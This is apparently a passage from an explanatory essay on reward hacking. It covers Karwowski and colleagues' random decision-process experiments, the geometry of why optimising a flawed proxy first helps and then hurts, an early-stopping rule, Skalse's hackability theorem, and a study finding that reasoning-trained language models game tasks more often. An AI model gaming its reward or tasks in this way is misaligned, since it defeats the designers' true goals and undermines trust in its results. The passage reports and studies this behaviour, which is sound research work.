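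*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) shows that a stronger search than standard reinforcement learning is possible. A method that uses a language model to write policies needed far fewer trials than reinforcement learning in the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments. In traffic and glucose, it also substantially beat the best policy that reinforcement learning found within the same budget. The experiment compared the methods on a single reward in each environment. Running both on one of the flawed proxies and scoring the results on the true objective would directly test whether the better optimiser exploits the proxy more.

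Pan and colleagues expect exploitation to grow with the resources behind the search. The original experiments support a narrower claim, that a more capable agent does worse on the true objective with some flawed proxies. Testing weaker agents may not reveal which proxies those are. Greater capability can also help, as it did with the pacifist plane.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of language models. The models trained to reason by reinforcement learning gamed their tasks 32% to 170% more often than their predecessors.

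## Random decision problems with the strength of optimisation as a dial

Pan and colleagues chose their nine flawed rewards by hand. Karwowski and colleagues instead generated thousands of small decision problems, drew the true rewards and proxies at random, and varied the strength of optimisation with a single number.

### Random problems, blended proxies

Each problem is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It has a set of situations, called states, and a set of actions. The current state and the action taken determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns points to each step, and a discount factor makes later points count for less. A policy's return is the expected total of its discounted points.

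The team used square grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, branching trees, and random networks of 2 to 512 states. For each problem they drew two reward functions from the same distribution and treated one as the true reward. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to almost a separate draw. Every reward function gave points only for reaching a final state, so even the most distant proxy had something in common with the true reward.

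The dial, called optimisation pressure, runs from 0, where the policy picks its actions at random, to 1, where it is the best possible policy for the proxy. In one version, the policy maximises the proxy reward plus α times a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. In the other, it chooses actions more often the better they are in the long run, with more randomness when α is high. In both versions the pressure is e^(−α), so an α of 1 gives 0.37 and an α of 0.1 gives 0.90. The choice of version made little difference to the results.

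To measure harm, the team rescaled the true reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The normalised drop height is then

highest true reward at any setting of the dial − true reward at full optimisation

If the true reward climbs to 0.8 and ends at 0.7, the drop height is 0.1. If the true reward is highest at the end, the drop height is zero. The 2023 preprint by Karwowski and colleagues reverses the subtraction, which would make every drop negative, although the text describes a loss and counts positive values. The version published in 2024 corrects the main definition but leaves the reversed formula in an appendix.

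### How often the true reward fell

The experiment produced 30,400 data points, from 3,040 runs with ten proxies each. In 19.3% of the data points, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. In the rest, the fully optimised policy earned at least as much true reward as any policy produced under less pressure.

That percentage depends on the mix of problems and proxies. It also includes every fall, however small. The sizes follow a roughly exponential distribution, so most falls were small and large ones were rare.

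The team ran follow-up experiments on random networks, varying one setting at a time to find out which ones matter. The averages below come from straight lines fitted to the results and include the cases without a fall. The distance between two rewards is an angle. At 0° they rank all policies identically, and at 90° they are unrelated.

| Setting | Average drop, as a share of the possible range | Variation explained |
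|---|---|---|
| Distance of the proxy | 0.5% at 30°, 1.7% at 60°, 3.0% at 90° | 8% |
| Discount factor | 0.3% near 0, 1.0% near 1 | 0.5% |
| Number of actions | About 0.1 points lower for every ten extra actions | 0.4% |
| Number of states | No clear effect | Almost none |

The proxy's distance from the true reward mattered most. More distant proxies also became harmful at lower optimisation pressure. The true reward peaked at a pressure of about 0.94 for a proxy at 30° and 0.83 for one at 90°.

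Short-sighted agents, those with a low discount factor, suffered smaller falls. The effect is statistically clear but tiny. It also doesn't show that designers with long-term goals should build short-sighted agents, because the same discount factor applied to the true reward, so the designers in these problems were as short-sighted as their agents. Jiang and colleagues judged every plan in their planning experiments over the same long horizon, which makes those experiments better evidence on that point.

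More surprisingly, falls were not larger in problems with more states. With two actions, a problem with 8 states has 256 policies that never randomise, and one with 64 states has about 18 quintillion. If a larger range of possible behaviour were harmful in itself, as it sometimes was for program repair, falls should have grown with it.

### Why optimisation helps first and hurts later

Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation for the falls, which they also set out in a blog post. For any policy, one can count how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

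If we use the counts as coordinates, each policy is a point, and the points together fill a solid with flat faces. The corners of the solid are policies that never randomise. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends only on how far its point lies in that direction.

The random policy lies inside the solid because it takes every action some of the time. The quickest way to raise the proxy from there is to move straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° from the proxy's, this first stretch always raises the true reward too.

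Eventually the path hits a face, where the policy has stopped taking some action in some state. The frequency of that action can't fall any further, so the path has to turn and follow the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. That direction may lead away from the true reward.

The table shows how much each reward changes per unit of movement if the two rewards have the same strength and are 30° apart, and all the movement is in one plane.

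| Movement | Change in proxy | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight along the proxy's direction | +1.00 | +0.87 |
| After a 50° turn away from the true reward | +0.64 | +0.17 |
| After a 70° turn away from the true reward | +0.34 | −0.17 |
| After a 70° turn towards the true reward | +0.34 | +0.77 |

When the path turns away from the true reward, the true reward starts to fall once the angle of the turn and the original angle between the proxy and the true reward add up to more than 90°. A smaller turn is enough when the proxy is distant, so distant proxies are more dangerous. The team also proved that the proxy never rises faster after a turn than before it. The path therefore bends further and further from the proxy's direction as optimisation continues, and the risk of losing true reward grows. A loss isn't certain, because a late turn can also point towards the true reward.

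The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. A designer who knows that the true reward is at an angle of at most θ from the proxy can stop when the proxy's rate of gain drops below sin θ times its rate in open space, which is half that rate when θ is 30°. The rule would stop the search in both of the last two rows of the table, because the proxy rises equally fast in both and the designer can't tell them apart.

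In the experiments, this cautious rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of problem. Even when full optimisation caused a fall, stopping early was better on average only if the fall exceeded about a fifth of the possible range. In most of these problems, designers would have done better to optimise the flawed proxy fully.

### A problem with two states

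The team's own example has two states, here called A and B, two actions in each, and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent is equally likely to start in either state.

| Action | Where it leads | True reward | Near proxy | Far proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90% stay in A | 0.170 | 0.248 | 0.325 |
| A2 | 90% move to B | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.165 |
| B1 | 50% stay in B | 0.538 | 0.467 | 0.396 |
| B2 | 80% move to A | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.114 |

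The solid is flat here, a four-sided figure with one corner for each policy that never randomises. These are the returns, worked out from the published numbers:

| Policy | True reward | Near proxy | Far proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A1 and B1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| A2 and B1 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| A1 and B2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| A2 and B2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The near proxy and the true reward have the same best policy, which is to move to B and take B1 there. Fully optimising the near proxy therefore does no harm, even though the proxy gets all four rewards wrong.

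The far proxy rewards A1 too highly, so its best policy is to try to stay in A. As optimisation gets stronger, the agent first learns to choose B1 over B2, which is better under both rewards, and the true return climbs from 2.4 to about 3.1. At that point the agent takes B1 about 95% of the time in B and still takes A2 about a quarter of the time in A. With further optimisation, the agent stops taking A2, the action that led it to the state the designers value most, and the true return drops to 2.5. On the rescaled measure the drop height is about 0.22, which is large compared with the drops in the main experiment.

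The paper's tables show that the harmless proxy is closer to the true reward than the other proxy is, although the text describes it as more distant. The harmless proxy is almost exactly halfway between the true reward and the other proxy. By the paper's definition of angle, it is about 15° from the true reward, and the other proxy is about 39° away. The corrected order fits the theory better.

Even after the fall, the policy is slightly better than random. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses a definition of reward hacking that requires the optimised policy to earn less true reward than a chosen reference policy. This example wouldn't qualify if the random policy were the reference.

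### An exploit nearly always exists

Such mild results can look surprising given the theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. This remains true when the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy or nearly deterministic.

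The condition is hard to meet because even a proxy only 1° away from the true reward fails it. From a point inside the solid, a small step at 89.5° to the proxy, on the side away from the true reward, is at 90.5° to the true reward. The step therefore raises the proxy very slightly and lowers the true reward very slightly. Such a step exists whenever the angle between the proxy and the true reward is above zero, so the pair is hackable. But a search that follows the proxy's direction would never take that step from inside the solid, because almost any other step that raises the proxy raises it more.

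Nearly all of Karwowski and colleagues' proxies were hackable in this sense, yet about four fifths of them caused no fall in true reward. This can happen because the theorem covers every pair of policies, while a search visits only some policies, in an order that depends on where it starts and how it moves.

Skalse and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot illustrates the same point without geometry. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic. The proxy and the owner's true reward form a hackable pair, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner prefers the reverse. A robot that starts by cleaning nothing and learns to clean the attic still makes the owner better off. The owner ends up worse off only if the robot gives up cleaning the other two rooms to clean the attic.

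In this example the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so there are eight policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that finite sets like this always have an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Rewarding the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is one such proxy here. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the small correction that the guarantee fails if the action counts of all the policies lie on a single line.

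The theorem therefore shows that an exploit exists, but not how much search is needed to find it. In the model of independent trials described earlier, it gives no value for *p*, the chance of finding the exploit in one trial. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and suggest that future work weight each pair of policies by the probability that a search encounters it. They add that some hackable pairs are harmless in practice, since an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change.

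*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A suitable proxy with much less information can still improve on current performance if the agent's capability is limited enough. This supports the idea that the same flawed proxy can be useful with a weak agent and dangerous with a strong one, but it doesn't give engineers a way to determine whether a particular agent is "sufficiently capable".

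### What random rewards leave out

A blend of two random rewards does not closely resemble a designer's mistake. The scanner in the cart example, for instance, is accurate for ordinary loading and completely wrong for shuttling. John Wentworth raised this objection in the comments on the blog post by Karwowski and colleagues. He argued that Goodhart's law is about proxies that break down in new conditions, not proxies that are slightly wrong everywhere. His example is a bounty on dead snakes, which worked as a measure until people began to farm snakes.

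One of the researchers largely agreed. The angle they use to compare rewards gives weight to all states and actions, including ones that a sensible policy would rarely visit, so two rewards can look close in ordinary behaviour and still be far apart by this measure. The mathematics is still correct, but a designer who has watched only ordinary behaviour may badly underestimate the angle.

The distribution of the errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the true goal plus a random error. With bell-curve errors, heavy optimisation does little harm. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the options with the very highest scores tend to be worse for the goal. Karwowski and colleagues drew every reward from a narrow range, so no single error could be enormous, and a bug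 that yields as many points as the one in Q\*bert could not occur. Their figure of 19.3% should not serve as an estimate for hand-written rewards with rare but huge flaws, where it may be too low, or for careful designers' proxies that are closer to the true goal than a random blend, where it could be too high.

The dial also leaves out the difficulty of searching. At every setting, the team calculated the policy from complete knowledge of the problem, so no agent had to find anything by trial and error. In one version, even the most random policies come from a calculation that already includes the best long-term plan. The experiment can show whether a proxy's best policy is bad for the designers and whether a half-optimised one is better, but not whether ten times as much training would find an exploit that a shorter run misses. Finding the exploit was the hard part in hide-and-seek and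 Montezuma's Revenge. The experiment is closer to the cases of errors in learned rewards and simulators, which agents often reached by gradual improvement.

Within those limits, this is the most thorough controlled test of optimisation strength on fixed proxies. Each problem and both rewards stay the same as the optimisation strength varies, and the count includes cases where nothing went wrong.

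The experiment doesn't measure subtlety. Exact calculation removes any difference between exploits that are easy to reach and those that are hard to reach. The states are only labels, so no one can judge whether a person would notice an exploit. The agent that keeps returning to A might be doing something absurd or something that looks reasonable, and the numbers would be the same.
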